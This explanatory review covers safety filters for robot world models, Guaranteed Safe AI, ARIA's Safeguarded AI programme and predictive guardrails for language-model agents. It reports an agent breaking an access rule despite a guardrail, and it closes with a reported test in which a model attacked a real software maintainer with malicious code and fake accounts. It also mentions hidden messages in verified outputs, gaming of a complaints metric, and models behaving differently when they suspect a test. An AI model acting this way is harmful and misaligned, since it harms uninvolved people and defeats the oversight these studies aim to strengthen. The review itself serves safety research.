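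Approximate model-based shielding is an earlier form of the idea. *Leveraging Approximate Model-based Shielding for Probabilistic Safety Guarantees in Continuous Environments* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2024) simulates many futures in a world model, DreamerV3, before each action and counts how many stay safe for a fixed number of steps. If the share of safe futures is too low, a backup policy takes over. The estimate covers only the risk in the world model, and after a switch, safety also depends on how well trained the backup policy is.

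### How the predictions go wrong

In *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, Hansen and Wang (2026) trained a world model with 350 million parameters on 200 simulated control tasks and found three kinds of error. The model may misrepresent the current image, for example by giving an unfamiliar maze the walls of a maze from its training data. It may predict nearly the same future whatever the agent does. It may also predict impossible events, such as the ball in the game Pong jumping back into play after a point.

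An error of this last kind can make a dangerous action look safe. In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) simulated a car driving into a forbidden area that the world model's training data did not cover. The model predicted that the car would jump out of the area to a safe position. The survey *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains that planning increases the danger, because a planner that searches for good predicted outcomes tends to find actions whose outcomes the model overestimates.

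Hansen and Wang tested three warning signals that need no labelled failures. The first turns a predicted latent state into an image, encodes the image again and measures how much the latent state has changed. The second measures how much a prediction shifts while the network is computing it, and the third measures how much it varies between random seeds. On about 9,000 held-out recordings, each signal's correlation with prediction quality had an absolute value of about 0.8. They conclude that hallucination is mainly caused by missing data. When they collected 50 new recordings per unfamiliar task, choosing actions for which the first signal was high, the average task score rose from 0.28 to 0.33. The average score was 0.36 with recordings from an expert policy.

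Those 9,000 recordings came from the same tasks as the training data, so the correlation shows that the signals can reveal gaps in the data. It does not show that they can detect a change in the environment that leaves every image looking familiar. *MEND* (2026) proposes correcting the suspicious parts of a predicted latent state by moving them towards valid ones, but the corrected prediction may be more plausible and still wrong.

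### Disagreement as a warning sign

The most common warning signal is ensemble disagreement. Engineers train several networks on the same data from different starting weights. Their predictions usually agree where data is plentiful and differ where it is scarce.

UNISafe, the filter that Seo and colleagues built, treats strong disagreement as a failure in its own right. If u is the disagreement about the latest transition, the filter replaces l(z) with

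min{ l(z), κ · (ε − u) }

where ε is a threshold and κ a positive constant. The value function then steers the robot away from unfamiliar situations as well as from known failures. Seo and colleagues set ε by conformal prediction, so that most transitions in recordings like the training data fall below it. This limits false alarms. It places no limit on missed dangers, because the calibration data contains no unfamiliar transitions. In a test with a simulated car, raising ε by 0.3 cut the share of unsafe states that the filter recognised from 95% to 43%.

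In another simulation, a robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without dropping the top one. These are the results from 1,000 random starting positions:

| Filter | Succeeded safely | Failed | Ran out of time | Actions replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Latent filter without disagreement | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
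| UNISafe with a cruder measure of disagreement | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

The cruder measure also responds to randomness in the environment that no amount of data would remove. It led to slightly fewer failures than the standard version but left many tasks unfinished. Seo and colleagues also tested UNISafe on a real robot arm playing the block-stacking game Jenga. When they replayed 50 action sequences that had toppled the tower, UNISafe reduced failures. They state that the filter has no formal guarantee against failure because the conformal calibration covers only one component.

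Disagreement is less reliable over long predictions. In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) ran widely used Dreamer-type world models for 50 steps without new images on four simulated tasks. When the models started from unfamiliar states, disagreement was high at first but soon fell to its normal level, while the predicted body positions moved further from the true ones. The predicted states seemed to drift back towards familiar ones, where the networks agree. The models also predicted more reward than the same actions earned in the simulator, probably because the familiar states came from successful behaviour.

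UNISafe would partly avoid this problem, because its value function keeps the worst moment of a predicted future, including an early peak in disagreement. But Berger and colleagues also started from familiar states, and there the errors grew in the same way while disagreement stayed low throughout.

### The slippery car

In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) show that disagreement can miss an error even one step ahead. They trained a world model on 1,500 recordings of a simulated car among obstacles, then added a slippery zone, absent from the recordings, in which the car moves 1.5 times as fast.

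The car hit an obstacle under each of the three existing filters tested. LatentSafe, the basic latent filter, makes no adjustment for model error. UNISafe's disagreement score stayed below its threshold until the collision, and a map of the score showed no difference between the inside and the outside of the zone. Each network in the ensemble received a familiar position and steering command, and predicted the movement that had always followed in training. All of them were wrong in the same way, so adding more networks trained on the same data would not have helped.

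The third filter, ACoFi, compares the value of the chosen action with a target computed from the next state, and becomes more cautious if the value was too high. For several steps after the car entered the zone, this check found no problem, because both sides of the comparison came from a value function that had learned from simulated futures in which the car moves at its normal speed.

The distance between the latent state the world model predicted and the one the encoder inferred from the next image did rise sharply as soon as the car sped up.

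### Enlarging the uncertainty set after a missed prediction

Cao and Bansal base their own filter on this distance, eₜ = ‖zₜ − ẑₜ‖. Around each new prediction they draw a ball of radius q, which serves as an uncertainty set, and they use the lowest value inside it:

V̄(ẑ) = min of V(z) over all z with ‖z − ẑ‖ ≤ q

If V̄ is at or below the threshold, the fallback policy takes over. As long as predictions are accurate, the ball is small and V̄ is close to V.

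Adaptive conformal inference, which Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès introduced in 2021, sets the radius. Unlike ordinary conformal prediction, which fixes its threshold in advance, it adjusts after every step. The radius qₜ is the level that a share 1 − αₜ of past errors did not exceed, and

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + λ · (α − missₜ)

where missₜ is 1 if the latest error exceeded the radius and 0 otherwise. In the arm simulation, α was 0.2 and λ was 0.05, so each miss lowered αₜ by 0.04 and each accurate prediction raised it by 0.01. These changes balance when one prediction in five misses. After five misses in a row from the starting value, αₜ reaches zero and the radius takes its maximum, q_max. This cap, which Cao and Bansal choose from calibration runs, limits how far the search can go among latent states that may correspond to nothing physical. The filter also starts each run at the maximum, because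 it has no errors to learn from yet.

The filter can react only after a prediction has failed. A car that meets its first slippery patch one step before an obstacle will hit the obstacle if the radius has shrunk by then. Some errors also don't show up in the images beforehand. If paint hides the rot in a footbridge, the predictions match the camera images until the bridge breaks.

### Tests on robot arms

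In a simulated test, a robot arm had to place a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. Cao and Bansal trained the world model on 3,000 recordings, of which 1,286 were failures. They tested the filters first with the model's own errors, then with two disturbances. One changed the length of the time step, and the other gave the world model images that were two or four steps old.

Without disturbances, the new filter had the fewest failures and about as many successes as the others. With disturbances, it had the most successes and far fewer failures than LatentSafe and ACoFi. UNISafe failed even less often but left many tasks unfinished, because its networks disagreed so often on this more complicated task that the fallback policy kept taking over and the arm stalled. The new filter also left more tasks unfinished under the disturbances. It pulled the arm back in time, but the task policy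 had never learned how to continue from there.

Cao and Bansal tested the four filters on a real robot arm whose task was to throw a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. They replayed 20 successful and 20 failed recordings in each of three conditions with each filter, for a total of 480 runs. In ordinary conditions, every filter prevented many of the failures. When the arm suddenly jerked the pan, only UNISafe and the new filter still prevented many. When the images were ten steps old, about two thirds of a second, the new filter prevented twice as many failures as the best of the older filters.

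These figures are rough because each condition had only 20 recorded failures. Even if a filter prevented all 20, the 95% Clopper-Pearson interval for its miss rate on such cases would extend to 17%. The runs also could not show the stalling that UNISafe caused in simulation, because in a replay the arm repeats recorded actions regardless of what has happened.

### What the theorem limits

Cao and Bansal prove a theorem about how often the prediction error exceeds the radius. Adding up the updates to αₜ over T steps gives

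average of missₜ − α = (α₁ − α_T₊₁) / (λT)

The value of αₜ can't go far below 0, because the radius is then infinite and no miss can occur, or far above 1, because every step then counts as a miss. The right side therefore shrinks towards zero as T grows, whatever the data look like. The cap q_max allows extra misses. Calibration limits these to a share α_traj of the steps, with probability at least 1 − α_cal, if the new run resembles the calibration runs. Together,

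share of steps with a miss ≤ α + α_traj + (max(α, 1 − α) + λ) / (λT)

with probability at least 1 − α_cal. With the settings of the arm simulation and a run of 100 steps, the limit is 47% of steps, with probability 95%. For ten seconds on the real arm it is 56%, with probability 75%.

Even a much lower limit would not limit accidents, because a car whose error exceeds the radius on only 3 steps out of 100 easily meets it, and those may be the 3 steps before a collision. An error inside the radius does not prove safety either. The filter's ball then contains the state inferred from the next image, but the filter evaluates every state in the ball with V, which was learned from the faulty world model, as was the fallback policy. Cao and Bansal acknowledge that their method is reactive and gives no formal safety guarantee. They add that the filter's interventions can make a run unlike the calibration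 runs, in which case the theorem no longer applies.

### Does a policy without a world model contain one anyway?

Many robots have no explicit world model because engineers trained their policies directly by trial and error. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that if such a policy is competent at a wide enough range of goals, one can compute an accurate model of the environment from its choices.

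In their setting, a goal is a sequence of up to n subgoals, such as reaching a door and then opening it, or a choice between several sequences. The agent is competent if, for every such goal, its probability of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible. The theorem assumes that

- the environment has finitely many states, at least two actions, and transition probabilities that never change;
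- the agent can get from any state to any other;
- the agent sees the full state and follows a deterministic policy.

If P is the true probability that an action in one state leads to a certain other state, the agent's choices then determine an estimate P̂ with

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

In the proof, the agent chooses between pairs of goals. Suppose we want to know how often a robot slips when it steps onto a certain plank. Its first action commits it to one of two goals: slipping at most k times in its next 100 steps onto the plank, or slipping more than k times. A competent agent picks the goal it is more likely to achieve. If its choice changes when k reaches 20, the probability of slipping must be about 20%.

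For n = 101 and δ = 10%, the theorem limits the error in a probability of 20% to 6 percentage points. For a probability of 0.1%, the limit is 0.47 points, almost five times the probability itself, so the agent may have no useful information about a hazard that rare. Guaranteeing an error of at most half that probability would require an n of about 8,900. Richens and colleagues also prove that if an agent is competent only at goals it must reach in a single step, nothing about the probabilities can be inferred from its choices.

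They suggest using extracted models to check the plans of agents that people cannot otherwise interpret. The theorem's assumptions limit this use where safety matters most. One assumption is that the agent can get from any state to any other, which rules out irreversible accidents. Another is that probabilities never change. The slippery zone breaks this assumption, and a model extracted from a policy trained before the change would also be wrong about the zone. The theorem also shows only that the policy contains the information, not that the agent uses it to plan.

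Full observability is the hardest assumption to accept for a robot with cameras. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes it, and also allows random policies, provided that δ is below one half. The theorem requires goals to be stated in terms of hidden states, so an agent can achieve a goal without knowing that it has. It fails if the goals refer only to observations. For example, an agent whose sensors always show the same thing can be perfect at every goal about its observations and know nothing about the world. People often judge robots by what cameras and logs record, which is closer to using goals about observations.

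An agent also can't be expected to be competent at every goal. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves that a suboptimal deterministic policy without memory falls short of any fixed standard on some sufficiently long goal. The paper therefore tests one transition at a time, using only goals whose best chance of success depends on that transition. For a transition with a probability of 20%, goals with n = 100 and δ = 5%, its bound on the error is 1.4 percentage points. However, its algorithm needs the true probability as an input and checks whether the agent's choices are consistent with it, so engineers can use it to test an agent's knowledge only of hazards they have already measured.

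## Do these methods extend to general-purpose AI agents?

Like a robot with a camera, a language-model agent that browses the web, writes code and sends emails observes only part of its environment and can take irreversible actions. But its environment includes people and their computers, and no engineer can list the possible states of either. The harm it can do is also harder to define than a fall or a collision.

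Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, argue that powerful AI systems should meet safety standards at least as strict as those for aircraft and nuclear power plants, and that testing alone can't show that they do. Their framework has three parts: a safety specification, an environment model (which they call a world model even when experts write it by hand) and a verifier. The verifier proves that the AI meets the specification in the world model, or puts an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't. The verifier can check each output before it takes effect, as a shield does, so nobody has to understand how the AI works internally.

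Each part can be more or less ambitious:

| Part | Weak version | Stronger version | Most ambitious version |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | A trained black-box simulator | Causal models that experts have fully audited | None, because the guarantee holds in every possible world |
| Safety specification | The intuitions of human judges | Hand-written rules for a few properties | Everything people might want, in every context |
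| Verifier | Ad hoc tests | A proven limit on the probability of failure | The same, with a proof short enough for people to read |

The verifier's proof is about the world model, so errors in the model weaken the real-world safety guarantee, and these errors compound over a run. By Dalrymple and colleagues' formula, if the model has at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong at each step, a proof of safety over 1,000 steps guarantees only a 37% probability of safety in reality.

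### Why people are the hardest part to model

The difficulty of the three parts depends on the task. One of the paper's examples is an AI that translates programs from one language to another. The specification is that the translation behaves identically to the original, and the world model covers only the permitted inputs and what an attacker can do. Another example is a household robot whose specification includes that no human comes to harm, which requires a model of what the people in the house will do.

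The world model is the hardest part for an agent that acts on the internet or among people. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both accurate and understandable, since an accurate one would be a human-level AI. They suggest modelling each person as a set of possible behaviours, without assigning probabilities, and requiring the proof to hold for every behaviour in the set. This is the same worst-case approach as in a robust MDP.

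Suppose an agent writes to customers about overdue bills, and the specification limits the probability that a message causes serious distress to 0.1%. If the world model allows any customer reaction, every message might cause distress, so the verifier rejects them all. An engineer would have to rule out some reactions before the verifier could accept any message, but nobody has the necessary knowledge of people in a form that a proof could use.

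The specification is also difficult to write, because proving that a chatbot never gives harmful advice requires a model of what happens when people follow the advice. Dalrymple and colleagues consider specifying instead that the chatbot never gives advice it believes to be harmful, but this requires a reliable way to read beliefs out of a neural network. A measurable substitute for harm, such as the number of complaints, may track harm well until an agent starts to optimise the measure. The agent could then reduce complaints by making it harder to complain.

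### The critics and the replies

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a software-testing library with about a million users, argues in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* (Hatfield-Dodds, 2024) that the framework still requires someone to show that the world model matches reality closely enough. He would rather spend that effort asking directly what could go wrong and why. He also points out that even a small language model, with a few billion parameters, is far too large for verification tools. The framework addresses this second objection by verifying the agent's outputs instead of its network, but the first objection is harder to answer.

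A dispute about DNA synthesis machines shows why. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, who co-authored the framework, proposed in an earlier paper that these machines should have to prove that the DNA they make is safe for humans. Hatfield-Dodds compares this to asking for a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) replies that a model can support a proof without being precise. A model that predicts only that the temperature will stay below 50 degrees may be vague but can still be correct. To screen DNA for viruses, a program could compare every viral protein the DNA codes for with every protein on the surface of human cells, and reject the DNA if any pair might let the virus into a cell. This would also block some useful gene therapies. If the protein model were right, no virus that enters cells in this way would pass the screen.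 But the proof would cover only cell entry, and DNA can do harm in other ways, such as by coding for a toxin.

In a comment on Ammann's post, one of the framework's co-authors describes a simpler machine that makes only the sequences on a list approved by a biosafety board. Proving that the machine does this is a realistic engineering task. The safety of the listed sequences then depends on the board's judgment, and the proof shows only that the machine makes no others.

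Another commenter asks how anyone could produce such a cautious but correct model of human psychology. This matters because Ammann intends the framework for AI systems that may be able to exploit the people they talk to. Part of her answer is to restrict what the AI can communicate. If the verifier proves that a solution is correct and that no other exists, the AI can choose only whether to give it, which conveys at most one bit. With 1,024 acceptable solutions, its choice among them could carry a hidden ten-bit message. A well-defined scheduling problem may have a single best solution, but a request for an email has a vast number of acceptable ones.

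Hatfield-Dodds, in a comment on the same post, objects that advocates defend the framework's feasibility by discussing narrow, well-understood systems, but argue for its importance by citing the dangers of advanced AI in general. Ammann concedes much of the point about scope. She does not consider the approach promising for chatbots, because language is too open a domain, or for problems that depend on what particular individuals do. She expects it to work for electrical grids and supply chains, where the behaviour of many people averages out, and argues that narrow applications could together cover a wide range of problems. Martinez Suñe responds to a different criticism, that the approach promises a failure rate of zero, by saying that it requires only a quantified limit on the risk and that the specification itself may include probabilities of harm.

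Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI able to carry out complicated harmful plans reliably would itself show that accurate world models are possible. But it would not show that a verifier could have one. A swindler needs to predict how one chosen victim will react to a message, while a proof of safety has to cover everyone who might read it. The AI's model may also be inside a network that nobody can interpret. They reply more generally that every safety strategy relies on assumptions about the world, and that a formal model at least makes them explicit so that others can challenge them.

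Both sides favor monitoring a system while it runs. A safety guarantee is conditional on the model, and a monitor can detect that the model is wrong, so Hatfield-Dodds goes too far in saying that monitoring would be pointless if the guarantee were real. The system then needs a safe way to stop, such as pulling over, for a car. An agent that discovers its mistake after sending an email has no equivalent, because it cannot take the email back.

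### What became of Safeguarded AI

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public research funder, has put £59 million into a programme based on these ideas, described on its *Safeguarded AI* page. The programme started in 2024 under David Dalrymple. It originally aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees, and to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that checks its outputs against a specification.

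In 2026 Nora Ammann took over as director, and in May she published a revised plan. Her programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), gives two reasons for the revision. AI had advanced faster than expected, so the programme moved £18 million from training specialised AI systems to building verification tools for any AI to use. International agreement on gatekeepers had also become less likely, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient to AI in general.

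The first applications are in cybersecurity. ARIA cancelled a planned funding round for systems that combine software with physical processes, though it let existing projects finish. It now funds eight cybersecurity projects, which range from containing AI agents to protecting the code on millions of Android devices. *ARIA: Safeguarded AI* (Innovate UK Business Connect, 2026) describes a further open call that offers each defending team £2.5 million to £3.5 million. The programme ends in late 2027. Energy grids and medical devices remain possible later applications, but nothing in the current plan would prove that a general-purpose agent will not harm the people it deals with.

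### What cheaper proofs change

Cybersecurity suits formal methods because much of the world model already exists. The definition of a programming language specifies what each instruction does, so engineers don't have to estimate it from data. A well-known example of verified software is seL4, the core of an operating system. Ammann notes that it withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter. Verifying it took 20 person-years.

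AI now does much of this work. In *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, Anthropic (2026) reports on a project with its partner Theorem in which its model Claude wrote machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, in some cases after fixing bugs it had found.

*Prediction* (Kleppmann, 2025) explains why language models are well suited to writing proofs even though they sometimes make things up. A small program checks every proof and rejects the invalid ones, and the model tries again. Nobody has to trust the model, because the guarantee comes from the checker. The search for safe controllers with CPLUS likewise used a reliable model checker to check the output of an unreliable planner.

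There is no comparable checker for a world model or a specification. If an AI writes a model of how customers react to messages, a program can check that the model is consistent, but only evidence about customers can show that it is true. Dalrymple and colleagues propose that an AI suggest specifications and look for cases where they give the wrong answer, but a person still has to recognise that the answer is wrong. Ammann expects that as AI takes over the proofs, trust will concentrate in specifications and assumptions, and she wants tools that help people audit them.

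So making proofs easier to produce leaves the model and the specification as the bottleneck, even in software, though the problem is much less severe there. One of Anthropic's proofs shows that single-threaded test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. It does not cover larger inputs or programs with several threads, and it assumes that the chip works as specified. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into verified systems through physical weaknesses in the hardware. Still, "no memory errors" is a short specification that experts agree on, and meeting it rules out a whole class of attacks.

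The same proof would cover very little for an agent. Software with no memory errors can still email a customer's medical records to the wrong person, and a specification that forbids this has to define who the right person is. Proofs are more useful for the software around the agent. For example, a verified sandbox could guarantee that an agent reaches only the files and network addresses on a list, whatever the agent tries to do.

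### Predicting consequences with a language model

Since nobody can write down a world model for the internet, some developers use a language model as one. Before an agent acts, the language model predicts what the action would lead to and whether that would break a rule. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well this works.

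They compared three arrangements. In the first, the agent acted without outside predictions. In the second, it could request a prediction and was free to ignore it. In the third, a guardrail checked the agent's proposed actions. The predictor received the action, the task history and the safety rules. If the predicted risk was too high, the guardrail blocked the action and prompted the agent for another. By default, the same language model served as both agent and predictor.

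The tests used two benchmarks. HarnessAudit consists of office-style digital tasks with limits on which tools and information the agent may use, and it scores safety and task completion from 0 to 100. IS-Bench consists of simulated household tasks, and a "safe success" is a run that completes the task and passes every safety check. These are the results without and with the guardrail:

| Agent | Digital tasks: safety | Digital tasks: completion | Household tasks: safe successes |
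|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 → 85.1 | 83.6 → 82.4 | 23% → 22% |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 → 72.2 | 88.1 → 88.2 | 20% → 33% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 → 74.5 | 85.7 → 77.3 | 28% → 21% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 → 78.3 | 89.8 → 85.2 | 28% → 26% |

The guardrail raised the safety score of all four agents on digital tasks, a better result than the paper's title suggests. On household tasks, it clearly helped only Gemini. Small differences in the table mean little, because when Zhao and colleagues measured Qwen without predictions three times on the digital tasks, its safety score ranged from 76.8 to 78.8.

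Optional predictions did not reliably help. They lowered Qwen's safety score on digital tasks by 3.4 points, and by 5 to 6 points when other language models made the predictions. Agents asked for a prediction in 25% to 47% of digital tasks. They usually changed their next action after receiving one, but the change replaced an unsafe action with a safe one in at most 20% of the recorded cases. In several runs, the agent treated a prediction of zero risk as permission to proceed, and in one it filed a compliance report that broke an access rule.

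The guardrail also increased the average amount of text that the language models processed per task, by a factor of 6.3 on digital tasks and 3.2 on household tasks.

### How good the predictions were

Zhao and colleagues also tested whether seven language models could predict, from recorded runs, if the proposed action or a particular later one would break a rule. Overall accuracy was often fairly high, but many models missed a large share of the risky actions. Both can be true because most actions are harmless. If 5 actions in 100 are risky, a predictor that labels every action "safe" is right 95% of the time but never catches a violation. Wang and colleagues likewise conclude that, for world models in general, accurate predictions alone do not make a system safe.

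For several models, the share of risks caught fell sharply after the first action, even when accuracy hardly changed. Predicting several actions ahead is difficult partly because the predictor has to guess what the agent will do as well as what will result. Giving the models the full rules for the task sometimes helped them catch more risks.

Another experiment kept the guardrail's decisions to block or allow each action but replaced its explanations with irrelevant text. Qwen's safety score on digital tasks rose from 85.1 to 88.6, while its completion score fell from 82.4 to 71.9. The safety benefit therefore came from the blocking, and the explanations mainly helped the agent find another way to finish the task. A third condition reversed the predictions, so that the guardrail tended to block safe actions and allow risky ones. Qwen's safety score was then 90.1 and its completion score 13.7.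 The safety score means little without the completion score, because an agent can avoid breaking most rules by doing almost nothing.

Zhao and colleagues then ran each proposed action in a separate copy of the environment and gave the guardrail the actual result instead of a prediction. Gemini scored 82.4 for safety, about 10 points higher than with predictions, and completed slightly more tasks. Qwen and GLM did not improve. Better information can therefore help a great deal, but only with some agents, and all three still broke rules. Checking one action at a time can miss harm that builds up over a run.

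One household run shows how the parts can fail together. The agent had to pour water from a kettle into a mug next to a live power strip. The guardrail blocked the action and recommended switching the strip off first. The agent tried, but the simulator did not support switching off that strip, so the agent proposed pouring again. The predictor still identified the strip as live but put the risk at 0.45, below the threshold of 0.7, so the guardrail let the agent pour. The run failed the safety check even though the first prediction was right and the agent had tried to follow the recommendation.

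### When the agent knows that the target is real

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute ran a cybersecurity test of Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, with access to the internet. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. According to the institute, no harm resulted. In replays of the scenario, described in the institute's report *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks. When researchers asked the model separately, it often answered that attacking would be harmful.

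If the model had attacked only because it mistook the maintainer for part of a simulation, the correction should have stopped it. The result is therefore evidence against the simplest version of the view developed in *Epistemic Traps*, that unsafe behaviour comes from a false world model and that correcting the world model removes the behaviour.

Correcting an agent's false belief changes what it does only if the belief matters enough to its choice. Suppose an agent gains 10 from a successful attack and loses 50 if the target is a real person. It attacks when it puts the probability that the target is real below 20%, so convincing it that the target is real would stop the attack. If it loses only 2 for harming a real person, it attacks even when it is certain the target is real.

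The replays do not show which of these agents the model resembles. It may have accepted the statement and attacked anyway, or treated the statement as part of the test and not believed it. Its separate answers make it unlikely that it simply didn't know the attack was harmful, but an agent can judge an action correctly when asked and still fail to use that judgement while pursuing a task. Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, but they also said more often that they were being tested. If that suspicion restrained them, they might behave worse in a situation they took to be real.

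Correct information about the target protects people more reliably when a component outside the agent acts on it. A sandbox without internet access would have kept the malicious code away from the project regardless of the model's beliefs or goals, and engineers can specify such a sandbox without modelling people. But it would also prevent the agent from doing legitimate work with the same maintainer. A guardrail that blocks only harmful messages must distinguish them from useful ones, which again requires a model of people.
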